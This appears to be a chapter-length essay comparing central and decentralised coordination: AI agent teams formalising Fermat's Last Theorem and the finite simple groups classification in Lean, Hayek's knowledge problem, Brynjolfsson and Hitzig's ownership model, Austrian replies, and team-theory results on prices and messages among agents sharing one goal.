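The first version of Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from August 2026, involved little central direction. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the people involved wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. After that they offered encouragement and occasional remarks about priorities. For example, a researcher asked the agents to finish Mazur's theorem, one of the main ingredients, soon.

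*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform of the same name on which agents divide the work themselves. An agent that cannot prove a theorem outright may submit a proof that relies on other statements, including ones nobody has proved yet. Lean checks that the theorem follows from them. Once other agents have proved those statements, the platform marks the original theorem as proved. The resulting question tree grows wherever an agent happens to be working.

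Earlier attempts without the platform had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of what remained to be done. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind Prove2Me. With the platform, they proved the theorem in eleven days, producing 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. They seem to have needed a shared record of the work more than a manager.

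One episode from the run fits Hayek's argument that useful knowledge is dispersed. On the tenth day, one agent gave another a step labeled "weeks". The second agent finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because a proof it had written two days earlier already contained the hard part in another form. A manager scheduling from the label would have badly overestimated the time, and the fact needed to correct the estimate was in the second agent's own earlier work.

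In November, Martin and colleagues ran a team of 1,000 agents, with one lead told to assign the work. The team was much faster than the August team, used a third as many output tokens (the units of text that a model writes), and produced a proof a seventh as long. These gains may not be due to the lead, because the November agents ran on a newer model and started with a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 results that the August team had already proved. They also used a shared database to claim tasks, so the lead may not have made every assignment. A fairer test would compare teams of 1,000 agents with and without a lead, using the same model and the same head start.

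Another comparison favours decentralised work, but it is even weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues compare their platform, Prove2Me, with a centralised swarm that took 30,000 agents and an estimated $100,000 to produce 130,000 lines formalising a mathematics textbook. Six agents on Prove2Me produced 151,000 lines from a different textbook for about $400 in subscriptions. However, the six ran on later models, the books differ in difficulty, and a flat subscription understates the cost of computing, so Chen and colleagues rightly decline to call the comparison an experiment.

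Each project on Prove2Me also has one central job, done by a human *captain*, who fixes the main definitions and an ordered list of milestones before the agents start. Without a common target, agents tend to write the same lemma in incompatible ways, so they can't build on each other's versions.

### Axiom Math and the enormous theorem

People directed more of the second project. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved the list complete in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and ended up with 43.1 million lines of Lean.

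Cureton, Ilin and colleagues gave the agents an initial plan, which they publish as a blueprint in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. It maps the milestones and the published works behind them. According to a Chinese news account, Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), Axiom's software split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. The finished code contains 2.05 million declarations, which are separate definitions, lemmas and the like. That is more than 5,000 per task, so even here most of the fine division must have happened below the level of the plan.

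In both projects, mathematicians had done much of the hardest work of breaking the problem up years before. The August agents followed three other mathematicians' version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Axiom followed the published literature. As in the vastly smaller 2018 experiments with question trees, somebody already knew how to divide the problem. The projects are excellent evidence that AI agents can carry out a good plan, but much weaker evidence that a centre can find one for a problem nobody has solved.

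### What the proof checker did for the centre

Lean also protected both projects from the hospital managers' mistake of drawing a wrong conclusion from correct answers. In Lean, the step from the smaller results to the larger one is itself a proof, and it fails if anything is missing, so a centre that uses a proof checker loses only time when it splits a problem badly. To prove that switching saved money, the managers would have needed the premise that every ward could use the new bags without extra cost, and the helper assigned to prove that premise would have failed.

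Because of the checker, problems found at the bottom of the tree also had to be reported to the top. While translating the classification, Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published arguments. According to Huxiu, the most serious came from a false claim in a 1986 paper, and the company worked with two specialists in the field to prove a new theorem that closed the gap. A human manager with a deadline might have told the helper to trust the literature and move on, but Lean would have rejected the resulting proof.

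Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. An agent may leave out a condition or prove something that is only vacuously true. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 per cent of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. On their platform, the captain has to confirm each definition and milestone by hand. An agent that has seen only the Lean code translates it back into ordinary mathematics, and the captain compares this translation with the source. Nobody has to audit the thousands of statements in between, because a badly worded one either still helps to prove the confirmed goal or is useless.

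Fermat's theorem was unusually easy in this respect because its statement fits on one line. The agents did check one another's intermediate statements, mainly to avoid wasting effort on false ones. On the last day, one agent found a counterexample to a lemma that another had approved. Nobody had tried to prove the lemma yet.

Even a perfect proof checker does not ensure that work is well organised. Because the August agents proved each statement in isolation, about two in five of the theorem statements in their proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Lean accepted the duplicates because a repeated proof is still valid.

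Both projects therefore relied heavily on exact checking to succeed, but few of the questions people hope to put to a decomposition tree can be checked exactly. When a helper reports that two fluids are clinically equivalent, the centre has to judge the report for itself. The orchestrators that Kim and colleagues tested made judgments of this kind, and their teams still amplified errors more than fourfold.

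## The case that AI lets the centre hold local knowledge

An orchestrator, like a planning board, has to work from what others report. Hayek thought a board would always lack the local knowledge it needed, because people could not pass it on in time, or at all. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens this objection by turning much of what local people know into data that anybody can copy, and by letting the centre process far more data at once.

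### Getting knowledge out of people's heads

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways AI makes knowledge transferable. Software can read old paper records. Models can learn skills from traces of people at work, such as transcripts and recordings of eye movements. Models also find patterns that no person could have listed, as in fraud detection. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now work out such things at headquarters from checkout data.

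The second route matters most for Hayek's argument because it doesn't require people to explain what they know. A model trained on a mechanic's decisions could learn to make the same calls, even if the mechanic cannot explain them. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes language models that learn from experts' decisions and then put the underlying knowledge into words for novices. This would suit a question tree, which needs written reasoning. The explanations would still need some care, since they can predict an expert's decisions well without giving the expert's actual reasons.

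The method also needs decisions to learn from. The pharmacist in the hospital example had never had to choose between the old fluid bags and the new ones, so no record of past choices would have revealed the $9 discount.

### Who should own the café

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig build their argument on a standard economic theory of ownership. Their model has a headquarters and two managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. The three first settle who owns the ovens and other equipment. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the *Shapley value*, which pays each party the average amount it would add by joining the business, taken across every order in which the three could join.

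A manager who owns the ovens could earn something even without headquarters. This fallback raises the manager's share of the proceeds, and so the reward for effort. But effort may be worth more if headquarters owns both cafés and runs them together.

Two numbers describe the trade-off. The *coordination gain*, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs the cafés jointly. *Local autonomy*, α, is the fraction of the value of that effort that a manager could realise alone. Suppose a little extra effort adds $1 when one manager works with headquarters and one café. If headquarters owns both cafés, the sharing rule gives the manager λ/6 dollars for the effort. If the managers own their cafés, it gives 1/6 + α/2 dollars. (Each manager also gets a further amount that is the same either way.)

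Comparing the two gives the first proposition, that headquarters should own the cafés if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone, α is 0.2, so headquarters should own the cafés if coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as productive.

For the second proposition, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add knowledge that only the manager can hold. A café's ovens are now useless to headquarters unless the person who knows that neighbourhood also takes part. Owning the second café therefore does not help headquarters in its dealings with the first manager, and the coordination gain disappears. The comparison becomes 1/6 against 1/6 + α/2, so the managers should own the ovens. They present this as a formal version of Hayek's argument. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can acquire it along with the ovens, and the first proposition applies again.

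The third proposition deals with the centre's capacity. There are now N managers, and headquarters can process only K of their cafés. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten managers and α at 0.2, the part in brackets comes to about 1.24. A headquarters that can process two of the ten cafés needs a coordination gain above 6.2, one that can process five needs a gain above 2.5, and one that can process all ten needs a gain above 1.24. The threshold depends far more on the share of cafés that headquarters can process than on the number. If the chain grows to 100 cafés and headquarters can process 20 of them, the threshold is still about 6.

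The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership can still be better below the threshold if headquarters' own effort is valuable enough. The figure of 6.2 also depends heavily on a harsh assumption in the equations, that a manager whose café headquarters cannot process loses the entire reward from dealing with headquarters alone, not just the coordination gain. If such managers kept the ordinary reward, the threshold for two cafés out of ten would fall from 6.2 to about 2.2. Extra capacity would still favour the centre, but much less strongly.

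A more serious limitation is that the model concerns incentives to invest, a narrower subject than Hayek's. Nobody in it makes a bad decision for lack of knowledge. Central ownership does badly in the second proposition because managers make less effort to learn what the neighbourhood likes. Hayek's worry was that headquarters would bake the wrong things even if the managers already knew what local customers wanted. The economist Avi Goldfarb, who wrote a published discussion of the chapter, has similar doubts. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he admits to "quibbles" with drawing sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism from the model.

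### Cookies, Walmart and market share

The chapter's best evidence that a centre can use local knowledge is decades old. In the 1980s, headquarters at the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to push, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The system used live forecasts of customer traffic. The co-founder Debbi Fields said a store manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". From 1987, Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked and how much of it.

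These cases count against Hayek's claim that central planning by its nature cannot take direct account of circumstances of time and place. But they involve local knowledge that is unusually easy for a centre to learn. A cookie shop makes the same few decisions every hour and finds out the same day whether they were right, so a forecaster gets plenty of practice. The hospital managers, by contrast, were making a decision they had not faced before.

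Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that a few companies have come to dominate American retail. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and only about a quarter in 2017. These figures are weaker evidence, because a company's market share doesn't show who makes its decisions. A chain with a thousand stores can let each manager choose the stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research to determine whether firms that adopt AI go on to centralise their decisions.

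Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that their argument has exceptions, which they expect to make up a shrinking share of the economy. Models do worst on rare cases, for which they have little data, and on the preferences of people with unusual tastes. Delay can also favour local decisions, as with a Mars rover, which has to act on its own because a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive. And since no contract covers every contingency, even AI agents may need the authority to act when something unforeseen happens.

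The exceptions could still matter a great deal to a question tree. Only one ward in twenty had pumps that did not fit the new bags, but that was enough to make the switch a mistake.

### Knowledge can travel outward too

Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise decisions but thinks it could equally decentralise them. In a franchise, the café manager often works from a manual, while headquarters has the knowledge that is hard to write down, such as knowledge about marketing and supply chains. If AI can extract tacit knowledge from a café, it can also extract it from headquarters. A restaurant owner with a capable model could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb cites a field experiment in which individuals with AI did as well in an innovation challenge as teams without it.

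Brynjolfsson and Hitzig had anticipated part of this. They grant that the same reasoning can favour local control when headquarters' knowledge becomes transferable, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb replies that coordination doesn't require central control. Shopify, for example, gives small sellers shared tools for payments and logistics, but each seller still decides what to sell.

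Making knowledge easy to copy removes one reason for leaving a decision with the person on the spot and one reason for leaving it with headquarters, so it does not by itself favour the centre. The choice between them then depends on how interdependent the decisions are. In a question tree this usually favours the centre, since all the subquestions serve a single answer.

### Computing the plan

Lange argued in the 1960s, long before language models, that computers could make central planning work. The fullest reply to Hayek's 1945 essay in this tradition is *Information and Economics* (1997), by the computer scientist Cockshott and the economist Cottrell.

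They objected to Hayek's talk of a "single mind" because no socialist had proposed that one person hold all the facts. A planning office divides the work among many people and keeps most of its information in ledgers and files rather than in anybody's head. A defender of question trees can make the same reply, since the person at the top of the tree never sees most of what the helpers read.

Cockshott and Cottrell also thought technology had overtaken Hayek's example of the shipper who fills half-empty steamers. American Airlines had built a computerised booking system, SABRE, and by the 1990s any travel agent could look up flights between almost any two cities. Some knowledge, such as which worker is best at which task, might be too specific to send anywhere. But a factory can use it to draw up its own schedule for meeting the centre's target, as plants in large companies already do. This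 comes close to Hayek's conclusion that planners would have to leave some decisions to the man on the spot.

Their most original argument is a count of the messages that a market and a plan each require. In their model of a market, every round of production takes four messages per supplier: a firm asks for a price, receives a quote, sends an order, and gets a dispatch note with the goods. Under a plan, the planning office sends the orders and nobody needs to ask about prices, so only the order and the dispatch note remain. Each firm also reports its stocks to the office. With 1,000 firms and 20 suppliers each, the market would need 80,000 messages a round and the plan about 41,000. The plan requires more communication in the first round, because every firm has to describe how much of each input it uses.

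The office could then compute a new plan in under an hour on a 1990s supercomputer. A market has to adjust through repeated rounds of actual price changes and shipments of goods.

The count depends on assumptions that Hayek would have rejected. The savings come in the later rounds, and only if the firms' methods have not changed, but Hayek thought constant change was the whole difficulty. A list of inputs and stocks also cannot record an idle machine next door or a supplier about to fail. Cockshott and Cottrell set aside incentives, so the firms in their model report honestly. They show that sending and processing a fixed set of facts need not be harder for a plan than for a market, but not that the facts on the list are the ones that matter.

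### A simulated contest

A recent simulation seems at first to favour the central planner. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) analyses a program that creates artificial economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. In each economy, the program runs a central planner, an ordinary market, and a "meta-market" with smoother prices and more protection against shortages. The planner receives demand data with an average error of about 3 per cent, while firms in the markets adjust their output over ten periods as prices respond to shortages. A separate part of the program then scores each system on eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality and corruption, and combines the scores into one loss figure, where lower is better.

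The planner did best in every test. In the first ten economies its average loss was 0.10, against 0.27 for the meta-market and 0.31 for the ordinary market, and the figures were nearly the same in five further economies. It also won under all 25 ways of weighting the failures. A search for shocks that would make it lose to the meta-market found none, though it took only eighteen steps for each type of economy. Fernández Salguero generated another hundred economies, and the planner won in all of them.

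Most of this success came from the program's design, as Fernández Salguero explains in the same paper. The program assigns firms to sectors at random, and in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors, or 41 per cent, end up with no firm. No firm may enter an empty sector, however high the price goes, but the planner sets a target for every sector. The planner also has a table, which the firms never use, showing how much of each good goes into making every other good. The program sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero, so the planner cannot do badly on that measure. The planner also has a rule for keeping up supplies of essential goods, and the markets have no equivalent, although shortages of these goods count heavily in the score.

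The advantage that matters most for Hayek's argument is that the program gives the planner an average of the hidden local information about each region, with some noise added. This is a version of the knowledge that Hayek said a planner could not get. The simulation also doesn't test a *polycentric* system, one with many partly independent centres, despite the title, because its regions make no decisions of their own.

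The program does support Lange on one point, since it solved the basic planning equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second. Fernández Salguero concludes that computing power is no longer the main obstacle, but that the benchmark does not refute the knowledge problem. A useful rerun would give each fact to only one firm or region, require the planner to request it, and let new firms enter.

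### Knowledge that does not exist until somebody acts

Economists in the Austrian tradition of Mises and Hayek reply that better data collection cannot give an AI system all the knowledge that markets use. They extend Hayek's 1968 claim that markets create some of that knowledge. Boettke and Giguère argue in *Markets and Machines* that the knowledge in a price does not exist unless people haggle, buy or sell, so without that activity an AI system has nothing to collect. Zou likewise argues in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* that a simulated price differs from one that people arrive at by risking their own property.

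Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, which argues against Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, among others, uses the example of the Sony Walkman. Sony's market research found no demand for a portable tape player that could not record. Co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway in 1979, and people discovered that they wanted one. No survey could have revealed this demand, because the product partly created it.

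The Walkman is a good example, but it supports less than the institute wants. Morita overruled the rest of the company, so the decision to try the product came from the top of a large organisation. He needed the market to test it, but a planner could also put a new product on sale in a few shops and see whether people bought it. The Austrian argument is therefore strongest as a case for trying things out. Showing that only private owners will try enough things takes a further argument, usually Hayek's point that owners bear the losses from their own mistakes.

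Another of the institute's examples, from the economist Israel Kirzner, concerns facts that somebody already has. The mother of a teething child pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes the child, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear plastic container. She had marbles in the kitchen and knew everything she needed to make the toy for less than a dollar, but she had not thought of it. Cosmos Institute concludes that an AI system could likewise hold every fact about an economy without noticing an opportunity.

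Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, add that centralising decisions leaves fewer people to notice things. They argue that if firms also have AI, together they will always use more knowledge than one planner with a powerful computer. "Always" is too strong, because a centre can use a thousand copies of a model to look for information, though copies of one model may all overlook the same things.

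In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu warned that markets may no longer use dispersed knowledge as Hayek described if a large share of humanity gets its information from one model. He also thought AI planning answered Hayek only superficially, partly because a well-informed centre may have bad aims. Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to extract grain while millions starved. Anyone who gives all the local knowledge to an orchestrating model has the same reason to ask what the model will do with it.

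At least one AI company, Thinking Machines, has sided with Hayek. It argued that pooling knowledge for a centralised intelligence "faces the same challenge" as central planning, according to a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report quoted on the blog Cafe Hayek (DBx, 2026).

The Austrian reply is weaker against most question trees than against a planned economy, because the answers to most of their questions do not depend on a market. A bag fits a pump or does not, whether or not anyone trades bags, and a conjecture is true or false before anyone offers a prize for it. The reply applies fully if the top question is what people will want to buy.

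### Question trees with long memories

A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can take in at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count longer windows among the advances that raise K, the centre's capacity. In 2025 they put window sizes at roughly 200,000 to a million tokens, or from hundreds of pages to a couple of thousand. Suppose each of the twenty hospital wards has 80 pages of records on its equipment and purchases. All 1,600 pages would fit in a million-token window. One helper could read them together with the question of whether to switch suppliers, so it would have the pump specifications even though nobody had asked about pumps.

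The helper might still miss the problem, because it would have to connect a line about pumps on one ward with a line about the shape of a bag, much as Kirzner's mother would have had to connect marbles with a crying child. The pharmacist may also never have written the problem down. A longer window lets the centre read more records but doesn't create them, so the hospital needs both of the changes that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe.

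A café manager works harder with ovens to fall back on, but an AI helper that wants nothing for itself needs no fallback. In their model, α is then zero, which reduces the third condition to λ > N/K. Once the centre can process everything, any coordination gain is enough to favour central control.

Taken to its conclusion, this argument favours having no tree, because a model that can read everything can answer the question directly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite two studies from 2025 in which single agents often matched or outperformed teams, consistent with Kim and colleagues' findings on tasks that are hard to split. However, Stuhlmüller limited each helper's context on purpose, to keep the reasoning visible. A model that reads 1,600 pages and replies "do not switch" may well be right, but a reviewer has no subquestions to inspect. An engineer who mainly wants good answers may accept that,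 but a safety researcher builds a tree mainly so that the reasoning can be inspected.

Long windows also allow a compromise, in line with Goldfarb's argument that knowledge can move outward. The managers could keep the tree but give every helper the original question and all the ward records. The helper working on clinical equivalence could then report that one ward's pumps would not take the new bags, although its subquestion was about the fluid. The helpers would no longer be isolated, and each would have far more to read, but a person could still check their questions and answers.

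None of this changes the position of the pharmacist, who is more like the café manager than any AI helper is. If ward staff know that headquarters will decide from the records, they have less reason to find out which bags fit which pumps or to write it down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list weaker incentives to acquire knowledge and skill among the drawbacks of centralisation. A question tree that relies on ward records would have the same problem, and its answers would get worse as the records did.

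## Whether prices carry knowledge when everyone shares one goal

Loyal helpers have no reason to exaggerate what they need or hide what their work costs, so one usual reason for charging prices does not apply to them. In 2022 Wei Dai argued online with John Wentworth, another writer on AI alignment, about whether any other reason remains. Wentworth had criticised HCH, arguing mainly that many problems are hard to split into parts. Dai replied that Wentworth was judging HCH by human organisations, whose members have conflicting interests.

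In Dai's reading of the economics of firms and markets, every standard explanation of waste depends on people having conflicting goals. Without that conflict, most of the waste disappears, and it becomes puzzling why large firms exist at all. This goes a little too far, since one of the costs Coase identified, finding out what the prices are, takes time even when people share a goal.

Wentworth drew nearly the opposite lesson from some of the same literature. He thought people need the information in a price to decide what to produce, whether or not they share a goal. He believed economists had left a gap by using conflicting goals to explain something that did not seem to require them. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who mostly seemed to want the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

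A third participant, from a team called Lightcone, described a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules, such as whether take-out food had to go in the oven for 20 minutes. They replaced the rules with a tax of $1 per *microcovid*, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. They calculated the rate from the value each of them put on their own life and the harm an infection would do. Anyone could do anything, as long as they worked out the risk and paid the house. The tax eliminated most of the negotiating, even though the housemates had trusted one another to be honest all along.

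The housemates' system is a good but imperfect example. Each housemate enjoyed their own evenings out while everybody shared the risk, so the payments may have restrained people as well as informed them. The housemates also calculated the price with a formula, much as Lange's planning board might have done, instead of letting a market set it. Still, the price would have been useful even if nobody had paid it. A housemate who cared equally about everyone could see that a dinner carrying 300 microcovids would do $300 of harm, and could then decide whether it was worth that much.

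Dai agreed that naming a price can settle a sticking point quickly, but doubted that this mattered for HCH. Working out what an action costs other people is slow, detailed work, but HCH has unlimited free labour to do it. Dai asked why shared goals and free labour would still not be enough.

### A team has one goal and scattered facts

Economists have studied a large part of this question since the 1950s, so the gap was smaller than Wentworth thought. Jacob Marschak introduced the *theory of teams* in 1955 and developed it at length with Roy Radner in a 1972 book. A *team* is a group whose members share one goal but hold different information. Each member makes some of the decisions, following rules chosen in advance to give the best average result for the whole team (Arrow 1982, *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*). A team has no incentive problem because its members have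 no conflict of interest (Groves 1973, *Incentives in Teams*), so its only problem is how to use what they know.

*Incentive-based Decentralization* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1987) gives an example that shows which part of a price system a team can do without. A factory discharges waste into a river and harms a firm downstream. The harm is between $1 million and $2 million, and only the downstream firm knows the exact figure. The factory can halve the harm by treating the waste, at a cost between $0 and $1 million that only the factory knows.

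If the two firms are a team, the downstream firm reports its harm, say $1.6 million, and the factory treats the waste if treatment costs less than half that, or $0.8 million. No money changes hands. If the firms have separate owners, the factory gains nothing by treating the waste, and the downstream firm may gain by misreporting its harm. Pratt and Zeckhauser design payments that make it worthwhile for both firms to act as a team would. The downstream firm must report its harm in both cases, but the payments are needed only when the firms' interests differ.

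Without the report, the factory would do best to treat the waste whenever treatment cost less than $750,000, half the average harm. If all the possible figures are equally likely, this rule gains the pair $281,250 on average, and the report raises the gain to about $291,700. The extra $10,400 would easily pay for a letter but might not pay for a long investigation, so even a team with no secrets should leave some of its knowledge unshared.

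### One exchange of messages

Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, used team theory to study how well Lange's scheme would work if the managers were loyal but had time for only one exchange of messages. To set incentives aside, they suggested thinking of each manager as a computer that an engineer programs to serve the whole system. Such a manager is closer to an AI helper than to the people in Lange's scheme.

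In their model, several production units share a material. Each unit's manager receives an amount K of it and also makes a local decision L, such as how much labour to use. The unit's output is

2aL + 2bK − L² − 2qLK − K².

The numbers a and b describe conditions that only the unit's manager can observe. Everybody knows q, which measures how much the material and the local decision help or hinder each other. Suppose q is −0.5, so they help each other, and two units share 10 tonnes of the material. Unit A has a = 4 and b = 6, and Unit B has a = 2 and b = 3.

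Whatever amount K a manager receives, the best local decision is L = a − qK. Putting this into the formula turns the unit's output into

a² + 2(b − qa)K − (1 − q²)K².

The manager's private facts now affect the value of the material only through the number b − qa. Unit A therefore reports 8 and Unit B reports 4. An extra tonne is worth 16 − 1.5K to Unit A and 8 − 1.5K to Unit B, and the centre should divide the material so that these two values are equal.

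| | Report | Material received | Local decision L | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 8 | 7.67 | 7.83 | 94.6 |
| Unit B | 4 | 2.33 | 3.17 | 18.6 |

At this division an extra tonne is worth 4.5 to either unit, and total output is 113.2. An equal split would have given 102.5.

The figure of 4.5 functions as a price. If the centre announced it, the units would ask to buy 7.67 and 2.33 tonnes of material. If the centre announced 6 by mistake, they would ask for 6.67 and 1.33 tonnes, leaving 2 tonnes over. Lange's board would then cut the price and ask again. But this centre knows the formula, so it can infer the reports of 8 and 4 from the requests and calculate the right division without a second round.

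The saving in this example is small, since each manager sends one number instead of two, but it grows with the amount of local detail. In Groves and Radner's general version, a manager with fifty local decisions needs to send only one number for each shared resource.

Here, each manager learned how much material the unit would get before choosing L. Groves and Radner excluded that order because they wanted to study a real shortage of communication, and with a formula of this kind that order works as well as telling everybody everything. In their version the centre speaks first, the managers reply, and then everybody decides at once, so the managers have to choose L without knowing their share of the material.

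Suppose that a typical unit has a = 3 and b = 4.5, and that each manager assumes the other unit is typical. The best rules then give Unit A 7.29 tonnes and Unit B 2.71, the managers set L at 7.07 and 3.93, and total output is 112.3. Because neither manager knows the other unit's actual values, they miss 0.9 out of a possible gain of 10.7.

Groves and Radner proved that sending the centre a and b separately, or any other detail of production, would not improve the average result of this single exchange. They also proved that as the number of units grows, the loss compared with full communication becomes a negligible share of the benefit. With q at −0.5 and a fixed supply, their model implies that one exchange captures 86 per cent of the benefit with two units, 97 per cent with ten and 99.7 per cent with a hundred. In a large group, the other units' good and bad luck averages out, so a manager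 can predict their own unit's share quite accurately.

This supports Wentworth on the main point, since price and demand messages are useful to managers who share exactly the same goal. But it does not support replacing the centre with a market, because the centre still allots the material and has to know the formula, including q. Groves and Radner also found that no common price exists at which the best decisions maximise each unit's profit. A manager who pursued only profit at the posted price would therefore serve the team slightly worse than one who followed the centre's rule.

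Conflicting goals make the prices more complicated. Groves calculated what the centre would have to charge self-interested managers to make them report honestly and decide well. The price generally differs between units. Even when all the units are alike, it falls as a unit takes more of the material. A single posted price, the kind Hayek admired, is not quite right in either version of the model.

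### Helpers who never talk to each other

Groves and Radner's managers exchange messages with the centre but not with one another, like the helpers in Stuhlmüller's question tree. In *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, Arrow and Radner (1979) examined how much a team loses from this isolation by comparing a team in which only the centre has full information with one in which every manager has it too. For a large team, telling the managers about one another's circumstances had almost no value.

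A defender of isolated helpers could reasonably cite this result, but it depends on the managers' circumstances being independent. If one helper in a question tree finds that a widely used database is wrong, the other helpers need to know, because they may be relying on it too.

In his 1982 paper, Arrow goes further and considers managers who send no messages. He complained that earlier economists tried to reduce communication but still insisted on a perfect plan. That approach makes sense only if communication costs almost nothing. Team theorists instead fix the amount of communication and look for the best plan it allows.

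In his example, several resources go into one product in fixed proportions, and each manager knows only the supply of one resource. Suppose a tonne of copper and a tonne of tin together make alloy worth $1,000, while either metal sells separately for $300 a tonne. The supply of each metal is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10 tonnes. The copper manager wants to commit exactly as much metal as the tin manager does, but does not know how much that is.

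Arrow showed that the best rule is to set the same ceiling for every manager, which is four tonnes with these figures. Each manager commits up to four tonnes to the alloy and sells the rest. This earns $3,693 on average, compared with $3,000 from selling all the metal separately and $4,333 if both managers knew both supplies. The ceiling therefore achieves about half of the possible gain without any messages. Sharing supply figures would add an average of $640, so it is worthwhile only if the messages cost less than that.

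Lange's prices would save no communication here. Each manager's supply is the same at any price, so the managers would reveal their entire supplies when they replied to the first announcement. When things are useful mainly in combination, it can be simpler for the centre to announce a quantity than a price.

### What free labour can do

Applied mathematics also uses prices to coordinate parties that share one goal. George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published the best-known version of this method in 1960, for planning problems too big to solve in one piece. A central program sets trial prices for the resources that several divisions share. Each division's program finds the plan that would earn the most at those prices and sends back the plan's profit and resource use. The central program finds the best mixture of all the plans received so far, calculates new prices from it, and repeats the process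 until no new plan from any division would improve the mixture. The whole method can run on one computer, where no division has an incentive to misreport.

The centre has to do more than announce the final prices, though. If a division can earn $3 from each hour on a shared machine and the final price is $3 an hour, it makes the same profit whether it uses no hours or ten. Only the centre knows which of these fits with what the other divisions are doing, so it has to tell the division how many hours to use.

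The method is a form of question decomposition. The centre asks every helper the same question, "What would you do at these prices?", and combines the answers. Anyone building a question tree can therefore use prices within it.

Free labour makes such prices quicker to find. Thomas Marschak's survey *Organization Structure* (2006) describes organisations in which each person takes in some numbers, passes on a result and then stays silent. Answers travel up a question tree in much the same way. If reading one number takes a minute, one person needs 1,000 minutes to add up reports from 1,000 units. If 111 people share the work in three layers, each adding ten numbers, the total reaches the top in 30 minutes.

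Adding is enough to find the price in the two-unit example. The person at the top needs only the average report, which is 6, and the average share of material, which is 5 tonnes. An extra tonne is then worth 2 × 6 − 1.5 × 5, or 4.5. Once that price is announced, each unit can work out its own share.

This partly answers Dai's question. Unlimited helpers could also pass every a and b to the top, but the person there has limited time to read them. HCH and Stuhlmüller's tree have plenty of labour, but each person in them has limited attention, so a short message that summarizes a lot of detail is still valuable. Such a message is less useful to a model that can read everything at once.

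*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) proposes using the same idea to coordinate AI agents. A planner writes a formula for how far the overall result falls short, then computes how much a small change in each agent's action would improve the result. That figure is the agent's price. The agent subtracts its own cost, which the planner doesn't know, and adjusts its action until further changes bring no gain. The method requires numerical actions and a smooth formula, so it doesn't work for most questions in words. Grassi concedes that it offers no informational advantage when all costs are public and the planner can assign actions. In a question tree the centre can assign actions, so the case for prices depends on whether the helpers know something about their costs that the centre doesn't.

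### The shortest possible messages

Hayek claimed that prices let people coordinate while knowing very little. Economists later turned this claim into a question that mathematics could answer, asking how few numbers a group needs to confirm that it has reached an efficient outcome. In their model, someone proposes prices and trades to everyone at once. Each person checks the proposal against their own circumstances and says yes or no, and the proposal stands if everyone agrees.

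Leonid Hurwicz, and later Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, showed that no scheme can confirm a good outcome with fewer numbers than competitive prices and trades, which take 40 numbers for ten traders and five goods. James Jordan added that no other scheme does equally well without leaving some trader worse off than before. The proofs assume divisible goods and, roughly, diminishing returns. They also assume that nobody packs two numbers into one, for example by interleaving the digits of 27 and 45 to make 2475. The results don't cover the effort of finding a good outcome, which can be greater. Marschak gives an example in which a procedure that reliably settles on the answer needs twice as many numbers.

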